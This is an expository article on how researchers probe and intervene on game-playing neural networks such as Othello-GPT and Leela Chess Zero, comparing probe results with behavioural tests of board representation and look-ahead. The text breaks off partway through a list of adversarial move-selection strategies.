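# When behavioural tests and internal probes disagree about what game-playing networks represent

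## The games, the networks and the two kinds of test

Board games are a common test bed for research on what neural networks learn because their rules are exact and a simple program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a game-playing network "knows the board" or "looks ahead". They can run a behavioural test, which uses only the network's outputs, such as the moves it chooses, or they can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

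The two approaches sometimes give opposite answers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe a chess position in which a queen capture forces checkmate in two moves. With two of the network's fifteen layers still to run, its activations translate into an 88% probability for the capture. In the final output, that probability falls to 6%, and the network's first choice is a quiet queen move that loses. Its play therefore suggests that it missed the mate, even though the activations in its middle layers suggest that it had found it.

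### The games

Apart from chess, the main experiments use three games with short rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the player then flips all the trapped discs. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. Pieces are never moved or captured. Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid, pushing boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

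Othello's turning discs make the board hard to infer from a list of moves. Discs never leave the board, so the occupied squares are the four central ones and every square that a move has named. The colour of a disc is harder to work out. Suppose a game opens f5, f6, e6, with letters for columns, numbers for rows counted from the top, and black moving first. The disc on e5 starts white, turns black after the first move, white after the second and black again after the third, although none of the moves mentions e5. In general, one has to replay the game to know who owns a disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) explain in *Emergent World Representations* that a weighted sum over the moves is enough to tell whether a square is occupied, but the full state of a square (black, white or empty) is generally a non-linear function of the moves.

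### Three kinds of network

A move-sequence model receives only the moves played so far and predicts the next one. It is built like a language model, with moves or squares in place of words. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained such models on up to 200,000 chess games. Li and colleagues then built Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model with a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They gave it no information about the rules or the grid layout of the squares. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training rewarded legal play regardless of quality.

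A policy network receives the board itself and gives a probability for each move. The main example here is the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with tree search, a program outside the network that tries out continuations. The network's probabilities steer the search towards promising moves, and a second output estimates the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The engine then plays the move the search visited most. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied a Hex player of the same general type, with and without its search.

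An engine with tree search is built to look ahead, so its play cannot show whether its network does too. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the search and studied a single pass of Leela's network from board to move probabilities. Without search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

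The Sokoban agents are recurrent networks, which carry activations over from one time step to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent. It receives the whole grid, runs its three layers three times, and then moves up, down, left or right. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game.

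Whether a network represents the board is a useful question only for move-sequence models. The other networks receive the board as input, so recovering the position from their activations would reveal very little. More useful questions about them concern things the input does not spell out, such as whether a Hex network detects a pattern that guarantees a connection, whether a Sokoban agent has a plan for its boxes, or whether a chess network uses look-ahead, meaning that it represents a later move in a line of play and uses it to choose the present move. The meaning of "world model", an internal stand-in for the state and rules of a game, also depends on the network. For Othello-GPT it usually means the current board, and for a Sokoban agent it has more to do with predicting what a push will lead to.

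### Probes

Each layer of a network computes new activations from those of the layer before it. At every layer, Othello-GPT produces 512 activations per move and Leela's network produces 768 per square. People can't read the board directly from these numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. They run the trained network on many positions, store the activations of one layer, and label each position with the true value of the property. Then they train the probe on most of these examples, leaving the network unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

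A linear probe uses only weighted sums of a layer's activations. A probe for one Othello square has a set of weights for each of three labels: "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. If a layer had just three activations, and in some position they were 2, −1 and 1, the probe would score each label by multiplying each activation by that label's weight for it and adding the results. *MetaOthello* (2026) used the same labels, and its linear probes recovered the board from models trained on several variants of the game.

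| Label | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| mine | 1, 0, 1 | (1 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 3 |
| yours | −1, 0, 1 | (−1 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1 |
| empty | 0, 1, −1 | (0 × 2) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −2 |

The probe outputs the label with the largest sum, which here is "mine". The softmax, a standard formula, converts the sums into probabilities, giving "mine" a probability of e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 98%. A real probe works the same way with hundreds of weights per label, and reading the full board takes one probe per square.

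A non-linear probe has an intermediate step. The version used by Li and colleagues computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. This lets it detect properties that no single weighted sum exposes. It also makes the probe more able to compute the property itself from information that the network merely passes along, so probe scores need a baseline for comparison.

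The property a probe tests for need not be visible on the board. Bush and colleagues labelled each Sokoban square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no such push followed. They could assign these labels only after the agent had finished the level, so a probe that predicts them well is picking up information about the agent's future actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) shows that a DRC agent's plan can be read without a probe, directly from individual channels of its activations.

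### Interventions

High probe accuracy means that the network's activations contain the information. It does not show that the network uses it, because the probe plays no part in choosing the moves. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, treats this gap as one of its main limitations. Researchers usually address it with an intervention, in which they change some activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Interventions take three common forms.

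Activation patching copies activations from a run on one position into a run on another. Jenner and colleagues start with a chess puzzle and a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece added. They pick alterations that strongly affect Leela's preferred move but barely affect a weaker network, so that crude rules of thumb would miss the difference. They then run Leela on the original puzzle, overwrite the activations of a single square at a single layer with those from the altered puzzle, and let the remaining layers finish. If the correct move loses much of its probability, the overwritten activations carried information that Leela needed.

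Ablation removes something, often by setting it to zero. In the example above, only the first activation separates "mine" from "yours". Setting it to zero makes the three sums 1, 1 and −2, so the probe still detects a disc but cannot distinguish "mine" from "yours". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports the same operation on a real network. The original probe was 99.4% accurate. After the directions it relied on were ablated, a newly trained probe scored 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels. This is good evidence against a second, linearly readable copy of the board in the same layer, but it doesn't show how the network's moves would change.

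Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Subtracting 4 from the first activation in the example changes the sums to −1, 3 and −2, and the probe's output switches to "yours". The experimenter then tests whether the network plays as if the disc had changed hands, because changing the probe's output is easy for anyone who knows its weights. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations of Othello-GPT step by step until their probe classified one disc as flipped, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. For Sokoban, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes interventions that changed the directions a probe predicted for the boxes, and the agent's later pushes changed too.

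### Behavioural tests

The simplest behavioural test is the legal-move rate, the share of positions in which the network's top choice is a legal move. Othello-GPT chose an illegal move in 0.01% of cases after training on random games and in 5.17% after training on a much smaller set of championship games. Before training, it did so in 93.29% of cases. To check that the model had not memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. This cut about a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

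The same idea yields finer tests with a suitable notation. Toshniwal and colleagues wrote each chess move as a starting square followed by a destination, so they could give a model a game and then only the starting square of the next move. Suppose a bishop is on f1 and the prompt ends with "f1". If the model continues with g1, it has probably failed to track which kind of piece is on f1, since bishops do not move sideways. If it continues with g2, where the player's own pawn stands, it has probably failed to track the pawn. Whether a chess move is legal depends on whose turn it is, where the pieces are and how each one moves, so a high score is hard to reach by accident. However, the test still checks only one move at a time, and a wrong representation of the board will often permit the same move as the right one.

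Playing legal moves is no challenge for networks that receive the board, so researchers test them with puzzles. A Lichess puzzle is a chess position with a single winning move and a known best continuation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 of them and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. These puzzles are a sensible place to search for look-ahead, but results from such a selected set do not describe the network's ordinary play. In Sokoban, each level is a puzzle. DRC agents perform better when given extra computation before they move, as one would expect of a planner, but Bush and colleagues point out that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same improvement.

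In constructed positions, the experimenter builds the board around the concept under test. The basic Hex concept is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. Lovering and colleagues place a bridge at random on an empty board, link it to the player's edges, and give the opponent a chain that will win if the player makes a mistake. They then add random pieces to make the position valid. When the opponent plays into the bridge, the network must play in the other cell or lose. They made 100 such boards per concept. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for having the concept, because one could also describe every one of these tests as "stop the chain that is about to win", a skill that requires no notion of a bridge.

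### Four possible outcomes

A probe and a behavioural test of the same property can produce four combinations of results. Each combination could be due to the tests themselves or to irrelevant information in the activations, or it could have a more interesting explanation involving what the network has learned.

| | Play shows it | Play does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds it** | *Innocent:* the property is present but idle, and the good play comes from simpler cues. *Interesting:* the network represents the property and uses it to choose moves. | *Innocent:* the probe worked the property out by itself, or the property has no bearing on the moves. *Interesting:* the network computes the property and a later stage overrides it. |
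| **Probe does not find it** | *Innocent:* the probe was too simple, had the wrong labels or looked at the wrong layer. *Interesting:* the network plays well by some other method that does not need the property. | *Innocent:* both tests were too weak or badly aimed. *Interesting:* the network has not learned the property. |

The table gives reasons to doubt that a high probe score proves a model has learned a property, or that a low one proves the property is absent, as researchers have often assumed. Agreement between the behavioural test and the probe does not remove the problem, since a probe can read the board perfectly from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information to choose its moves.

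Disagreement between the tests is not rare. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a small board game. Probes at every layer distinguished legal boards from boards that could never arise in play without error, yet the models responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves, as they did to any others. No impossible board occurred in training, so quite plausibly the models just had no occasion to learn a different response. A chess result is harder to dismiss. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares the board that probes decode from move-sequence models with the board implied by the models' move predictions. The two differed significantly over 15,000 test games.

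An intervention can often show which explanation within a cell is right. If changing the decoded property changes the moves as the rules of the game predict, the network uses that property. Without an intervention, even a close match between probe results and play leaves the question open. Lovering and colleagues paired the two kinds of test for nine Hex concepts and found them broadly consistent. However, they ran no interventions, and they acknowledge they have not shown that when a network fails to recognise a concept on a given board, this causes it to fail to use the concept there.

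## What a probe score shows about an Othello board

A property is decodable from a layer if a probe trained on that layer's activations predicts it accurately in new positions. This is easy to achieve in Othello because the list of moves determines the board. Activations that preserve the list therefore also preserve the board, and a powerful enough probe could recover it by replaying the game. It is a stronger claim to say that the network computed the board, meaning that it did at least part of the computation that turns moves into a position, so that a simple probe predicts the board more accurately from the activations than from a simple description of the moves. Neither claim implies that the network uses the board to choose its moves.

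### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained their probes to label every square black, white or empty. The linear probes did poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, mislabelling between 20.4% and 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer. On an untrained network of the same design, linear probes mislabelled 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network seemed to have made little difference to their accuracy.

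With non-linear probes, by contrast, the error on the trained network fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, while on the untrained network it stayed above 25%. For the model trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is non-linear "in an essential way".

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by the probe result, because the non-linear probe might itself have computed the board from a compressed copy of the move list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same possibility.

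The probe's failure on the untrained network is some evidence that the probe wasn't working out the board by itself, since a probe that could do so from any encoding of the moves should have succeeded there too. But the trained network might have done most of the computation and the probe the last step, and this turned out to be close to the truth.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses the network of Li and colleagues but labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", depending on whose turn it is. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%, which means at least 16 wrong squares per board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh,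 Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports the same gap in a model trained for that study. Accuracy stayed near 75% in every layer with the black and white labels, and rose from 90.8% to 99.5% across layers with "mine" and "yours".

The new labels suit the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, not on their colours. In the opening f5, f6, e6, the disc on d4 stays white, but it is "mine" when white is to move and "yours" when black is. The disc on e5 changes colour on all three moves but is "yours" after each one, because the player who just moved has captured it.

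A short calculation shows why a linear probe for colour fails on such a code. Suppose one activation, s, is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, t, is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when s and t are equal. A linear probe needs a weighted sum, as + bt + c, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

| Disc | s | t | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
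| black | 1 | 1 | a + b + c > 0 |
| black | −1 | −1 | −a − b + c > 0 |
| white | 1 | −1 | a − b + c < 0 |
| white | −1 | 1 | −a + b + c < 0 |

Adding the two black rows gives c > 0, and adding the two white rows gives c < 0, so no choice of weights works. A non-linear probe needs only two intermediate sums, s + t − 1 and −s − t − 1. If it replaces negative values with zero and adds the results, it gets 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues may well have learned something similar. They would then have read "mine" or "yours" from the network and computed the colour themselves, which is a much smaller contribution than replaying the game.

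The network's attention heads, which bring information from earlier moves to the current one, fit this account. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even moves as the game goes on. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern, even in a model with a single layer.

The linear probes therefore failed because of the labels the experimenters had chosen. The activations held an almost perfect linear record of the board, but under a description the experimenters had not tried. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and give the example of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron's value were the squared distance, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation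 of squared distance. A negative probe result therefore applies only to the labels and the type of probe the researchers tried.

The linear probe's success also changed Mitchell's mind. A linear probe is too weak to replay a game, so the probe's own computation is much less likely to explain the result. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

### Comparing models with each other

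Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to probing more broadly. They argue that a probe can rely on spurious correlations, and that it misses properties such as the spatial relations between squares because it does not show how information is arranged across the whole network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes the related point that using a separate probe for every square in Othello-GPT does not account for squares and colours being distinct concepts.

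Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. They then compared the models' activations with each other instead of with the board. They ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. In the supervised version, they paired the two models' activations at the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they used no pairs. They trained a second network to identify which model a set of activations came from, and trained the map to make that network misclassify them.

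After mapping, Yuan and Søgaard measured cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For models trained on random games, it ranged from 74% to 93% with matched pairs and from 73% to 97% without them. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model, meaning an internal Othello board, than the earlier probes gave.

That seems too strong. The comparison never involves the true board, so it shows that the models have something in common but not what it is. Two models could match because both record the latest move or the stage of the game. This is a real concern here because Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models in question still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate representation of the board that they used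 well to choose moves.

Their evidence about layout is more direct. In the positions they illustrate, they took the model's preferred move and found the other square with the most similar embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a square inside the model. For the two best models it was a neighbouring square, although the input doesn't state which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues had also looked for layout by plotting their probes' weights in three dimensions and joining the points for adjacent squares. The trained networks gave a fairly clear grid, but the untrained network gave a jumbled version of one, so some apparent structure can arise without any learning.

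### The board without flips

The worry about spurious correlations can be put into numbers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the distance between them is the headroom. The useful figure is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

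share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 1 means the probe recovers everything the simple features miss, and a share of 0 means it does no better than they do. For Othello, the highest possible share is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

The floor depends on which features count as simple. Garg tried three sets, each containing the one before. The smallest contains only the move number and the square's position, and a classifier trained on it labels 62% of squares correctly. The second adds whether anyone played on the square in the last four moves, who did, and how far the square is from the latest move, which raises accuracy to 66%. The largest also includes whether a player has ever placed a disc on the square, who placed it and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if no disc were ever flipped, and it raises accuracy to about 80%.

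That figure is high mainly because empty squares are easy to classify. About 46% of the squares in Garg's positions are empty, and the classifier can identify them from the record of placements. On occupied squares, it is right about 65% of the time when the labels are "mine" and "yours". The overall accuracy is then 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.65, or 0.81, and any accuracy above that depends on information about flips.

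Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 random games, took eight positions from each, and trained new probes on its activations. The floor varies a little with the classifier applied to the features. One version of the floor uses the best of several classifiers, including non-linear ones. Another uses only a linear classifier, making it a fairer comparison with a linear probe.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
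|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine/yours | best | 0.985 | 0.81 (best classifier) | 0.92 |
| mine/yours | linear | 0.986 | 0.803 (linear) | 0.93 |
| black/white | best | 0.892 | 0.80 (best classifier) | 0.45 |
| black/white | linear | 0.745 | 0.762 (linear) | −0.07 |
| black/white | linear | 0.745 | 0.80 (best classifier) | −0.30 |

The first-row calculation for "mine" and "yours" is (0.985 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.175 / 0.19, or 0.92. For the linear black/white probe with the linear floor, it is (0.745 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762) = −0.017 / 0.238, or −0.07. Garg calculated the shares from unrounded floors, so the rounded figures give slightly different results in some rows.

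The negative shares mean that one can predict the colours better by ignoring the network and assuming that discs never flip. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, or 73%, and the linear black/white probe is barely more accurate, at 74.5%. Li and colleagues' own linear probes were up to 79.6% accurate, which is above the linear floor but no higher than the 80% that the best classifier reached.

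None of this counts against the network, because mine/yours probes on the same network recovered more than nine-tenths of the headroom. A probe's score alone would not reveal whether the network had dropped some facts about placement while adding others about flips, so Garg also checked for this. Giving a linear probe both the placement features and the activations raised its accuracy for "mine" and "yours" from 0.808 to 0.989. For black and white, the activations added nothing.

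Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so Garg treats their accuracies, including the one behind the 45% in the third row, as lower bounds. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues labelled 98.3% of squares correctly. Against a floor of 80%, that would be a share of about 92%, level with the mine/yours result. The comparison is rough because the two sets of probes used different data, but it suggests that a non-linear probe can recover a disc's colour if it has enough examples to learn the extra step, and that the 45% is low partly because that step is hard to learn.

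The share also depends on the choice of floor. Garg notes that features which approximated flips by a rule of thumb would raise the floor and lower every share. A share of 0.92 therefore shows that the activations contain far more than a record of placements, but not that the network follows the flipping rule exactly. Nanda and colleagues have more specific evidence that the network keeps track of flips. Their linear probes, trained to detect which discs the latest move had turned over, reached an F1 score of up to 97 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms.

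Raw scores from different experiments are also hard to compare. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports lower scores for an Othello model than earlier work did, partly because the model was smaller and partly because the experimenters measured correlation instead of accuracy. In that experiment, the board was much less decodable from a "myopic" model, whose training discouraged it from preparing information for later predictions. The myopic model also learned the game less well, so myopia may not explain the whole difference.

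### Untrained networks and random labels

A floor shows what simple features of the moves can explain. Researchers have two other common baselines, which address different doubts.

A randomly initialised network with the same design as the trained one has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the moves because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Always answering "empty" gives the right label for about 47% of squares, while the linear probes of Li and colleagues scored 71% to 73% on the untrained network. Those scores are close to the coin-toss figure above, so the probes may have picked up little more than which squares were occupied. If a probe does much better on the trained network, training must have changed what the probe can read from the activations. The baseline cannot show what changed, because a probe would also beat it on a network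 that had only learned to store its moves in a form that is easier to read.

Even this baseline depends on how researchers build it. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network. A probe that always answered "empty" would do better, so the higher figures from Li and colleagues are the safer comparison.

Control tasks test the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for language models, where a typical probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same in every sentence. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

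In their experiments on the language model ELMo, a non-linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also scored 92.8% on the random labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and only 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. The non-linear probe's high score was much weaker evidence about the network, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling. Shrinking its intermediate step from 1,000 values to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

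An Othello version of a control task might give each of the 60 possible moves an arbitrary label and ask the probe for the label of the latest move. A low score on this task would show that the probe isn't flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels, but not that the network had computed any flips, because the record of placements could still account for a good score on the real board.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are quite unlike real linguistic tasks, because the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network. Control-task accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on the power of the probe.

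There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT computes most of the mine/yours board. Linear probes far outperform probes on an untrained network, and they recover most of what a board without flips leaves out. Yet a model can pass much the same tests without relying on the board it computes. Hazineh and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one attention head that played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes decoded the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where they were 90.8% accurate. That accuracy would close about half of the gap between Garg's linear floor and perfect accuracy. But when Hazineh and colleagues edited the decoded board in one-layer models, the predicted moves did not change to match.

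## Whether the decoded board is used to choose moves

To show that a network uses its decoded board, an experimenter must edit that board and find that the moves change as the rules of the game predict. A change in the moves isn't enough by itself, because almost any large disturbance to the activations will cause one. If the experimenter flips one disc inside the network, the moves that the flip makes legal should become likely, the moves it makes illegal should become unlikely, and the rest should be unaffected. The one-layer models of Hazineh and colleagues fail this test, but the eight-layer Othello-GPT passes it.

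### Flipping one disc

In the earlier example, white is to move after the opening f5, f6, e6. White has discs on d4 and f6, black has discs on e4, d5, e5, f5 and e6, and white's only legal moves are d6 and f4. If the disc on d5 were white, f3, g5 and f7 would also be legal, because each would trap black discs in a line ending at d5.

To make Othello-GPT choose a move as if d5 were white, Li and colleagues would proceed as follows:

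1. Run the network on the three moves and pause after the fourth of its eight layers.
2. Take the activations at the latest move and apply the non-linear probe, which labels d5 black.
3. Measure the probe's error against the altered board, on which d5 is white. Then change the activations slightly in the direction that reduces this error, leaving the probe itself alone. In symbols, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the list of activations, L is the error and α is the step size. Repeat until the probe labels d5 white.
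4. Put the new activations back and compute the next layer.
5. Repeat the edit after that layer and every later one, then read off the move probabilities.

The repetition in the fifth step is necessary because each layer also draws on the activations for earlier moves, which the edit leaves unchanged, so they still reflect the old board. In one case Li and colleagues illustrate, they flipped a disc after the fifth layer, but the sixth layer restored its old colour. After further edits, the later layers left the new colour in place.

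To score an edit, they count the legal moves on the altered board and take that many moves from the top of the network's ranking. Each illegal move selected counts as an error, as does each legal move left out. In the example, the altered board has five legal moves. A network unaffected by the edit would rank d6 and f4 first and fill the other three places more or less arbitrarily, so it could make as many as six errors.

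Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's board by simple addition, because labelling discs "mine" and "yours" made the board readable with a linear probe. To flip d5, for example, they would add a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction. The "before" errors in the table compare the unedited network's predictions with the altered board.

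| Edit | Method | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in legal play | step by step (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable in legal play | step by step (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | one added direction (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | one added direction (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move selected displaces a right one, so an average of 0.12 errors means about six wrong moves per hundred positions. The result for unreachable boards is the most informative because no game in the training data could lead to them, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow. Its later layers must apply something close to the trapping rule to whatever board the activations encode. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported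 near-perfect results from simple edits.

The edits also show which squares a move depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned to prefer strong moves.

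When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the board decoded by the probe changed but the network's moves did not change to match, because too little computation remained to turn the new board into new moves. A failed edit in a network's last layers is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the decoded board.

A successful edit shows that the network can use the decoded board to choose moves, but not that it always does. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probe had every square right and the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Late in a game,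 few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder method of finding legal moves may be enough.

Yet edits made after the thirtieth move still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find a legal move, or that it makes a quick prediction in early layers and refines it using the board in later ones. Under either account the network uses the board, but good play late in a game is poor evidence that it does.

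### One board under two sets of rules

*MetaOthello* trained single networks on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each game. It paired ordinary Othello with variants that use the same squares but different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

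The researchers trained a separate board probe for each game, then used the directions from one game's probe to edit the network's board representation in the other. These edits steered the network's moves nearly as well as edits using the game's own probe. For NoMidFlip this is not very surprising, because in some layers the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so swapping them barely changed the edit. For DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67, but the swap still worked. The network seems to use largely the same board representation to choose moves under both sets of rules.

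The board doesn't determine which rules apply. Many move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different positions. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the two games. When they added it at the fifth layer, the network shifted towards moves legal under NoMidFlip, but probes decoded the NoMidFlip board about as accurately as before.

They then traced this signal to three components in the fourth and fifth layers and steered those directly. They measured the effect only on moves that are legal in exactly one of the two games. Before steering, 48% of the probability on these moves was on those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering one way raised this to 68%, and steering the other way cut it to 1%. Steering a comparable component in the fifth layer had no effect. A network's moves can therefore change a great deal while its decoded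 board stays almost the same, so a mismatch between the two does not prove that the board is unused.

With DelFlank, by contrast, the decoded board and the network's moves changed together. Long move lists are rarely legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in both at the tenth move. On long lists that are legal in both, probes at the fifth layer decoded the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Adding the DelFlank direction at the second layer raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77% and shifted the network's moves towards DelFlank.

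### A board built from local rules

How Othello-GPT computes its board is a separate question. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report posted online under a pseudonym, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) found evidence of many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. One such rule might cover only the last move of the opening above: if a player who holds e4 has just played e6, and the opponent holds e5, then e5 changes hands. Othello-GPT appears to have learned many special cases like this, whereas a programmer would write the flipping rule once and apply it to every square and direction. However, jylin04 and colleagues could not rule out that it also has a single compact method.

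This finding is consistent with the probes and the edits. The probes show that the board is present, the edits show that later layers act on it, and the local rules describe how the network computes it. Othello-GPT has a "world model" if the term means an internal representation of the current position, but the evidence suggests it does not have one if the term also requires the rules of the game in a general form.

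The network's design could explain why it would use such a collection of rules. The natural way to track a board is to update it once per move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about one layer per move to do this, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. One commenter on the jylin04 report thought that a large set of rules might be close to the best this design allows.

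A patchwork of rules could work in almost every position and fail in the few it doesn't cover. These failures would barely lower the average legal-move rate, so finding them requires a deliberate search.

### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on chess transcripts, decoded the board from its activations with linear probes, and edited those activations to test whether the model relied on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, cite that work and the Othello edits as the source of the hypothesis that the decoded board helps cause a model's moves. They rejected the hypothesis for most of their chess models based on their results.

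They began with soundness, which requires a model to choose a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that has not ended the game. A single illegal move refutes soundness, which no number of legal moves on test games can establish. They did not ask for completeness, the ability to produce every legal game, because it is theoretically impossible to learn from examples alone.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first training method was ordinary next-move prediction. The second rewarded the model for spreading its probability evenly over all legal moves. The third and fourth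 were the same as the first and second, but with a linear board probe trained jointly with the model.

On 10,000 unseen games, between 94.65% and 99.98% of the models' moves were legal, and every model trained on one of the three largest sets exceeded 99.7%. Balogh and Jelasity then had a program play White against each model. The program made only legal moves, and it won the contest if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. They repeated this from 1,000 openings of ten moves, taken from the model's training data, with five ways of choosing White's moves:

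- **Random:** any legal move.
- **Most probable:** the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.
- **Least probable:** the legal move to which it gives the lowest, a method taken from the detour test discussed later.
- **Board error:** the legal move after which the probe's board is most wrong.
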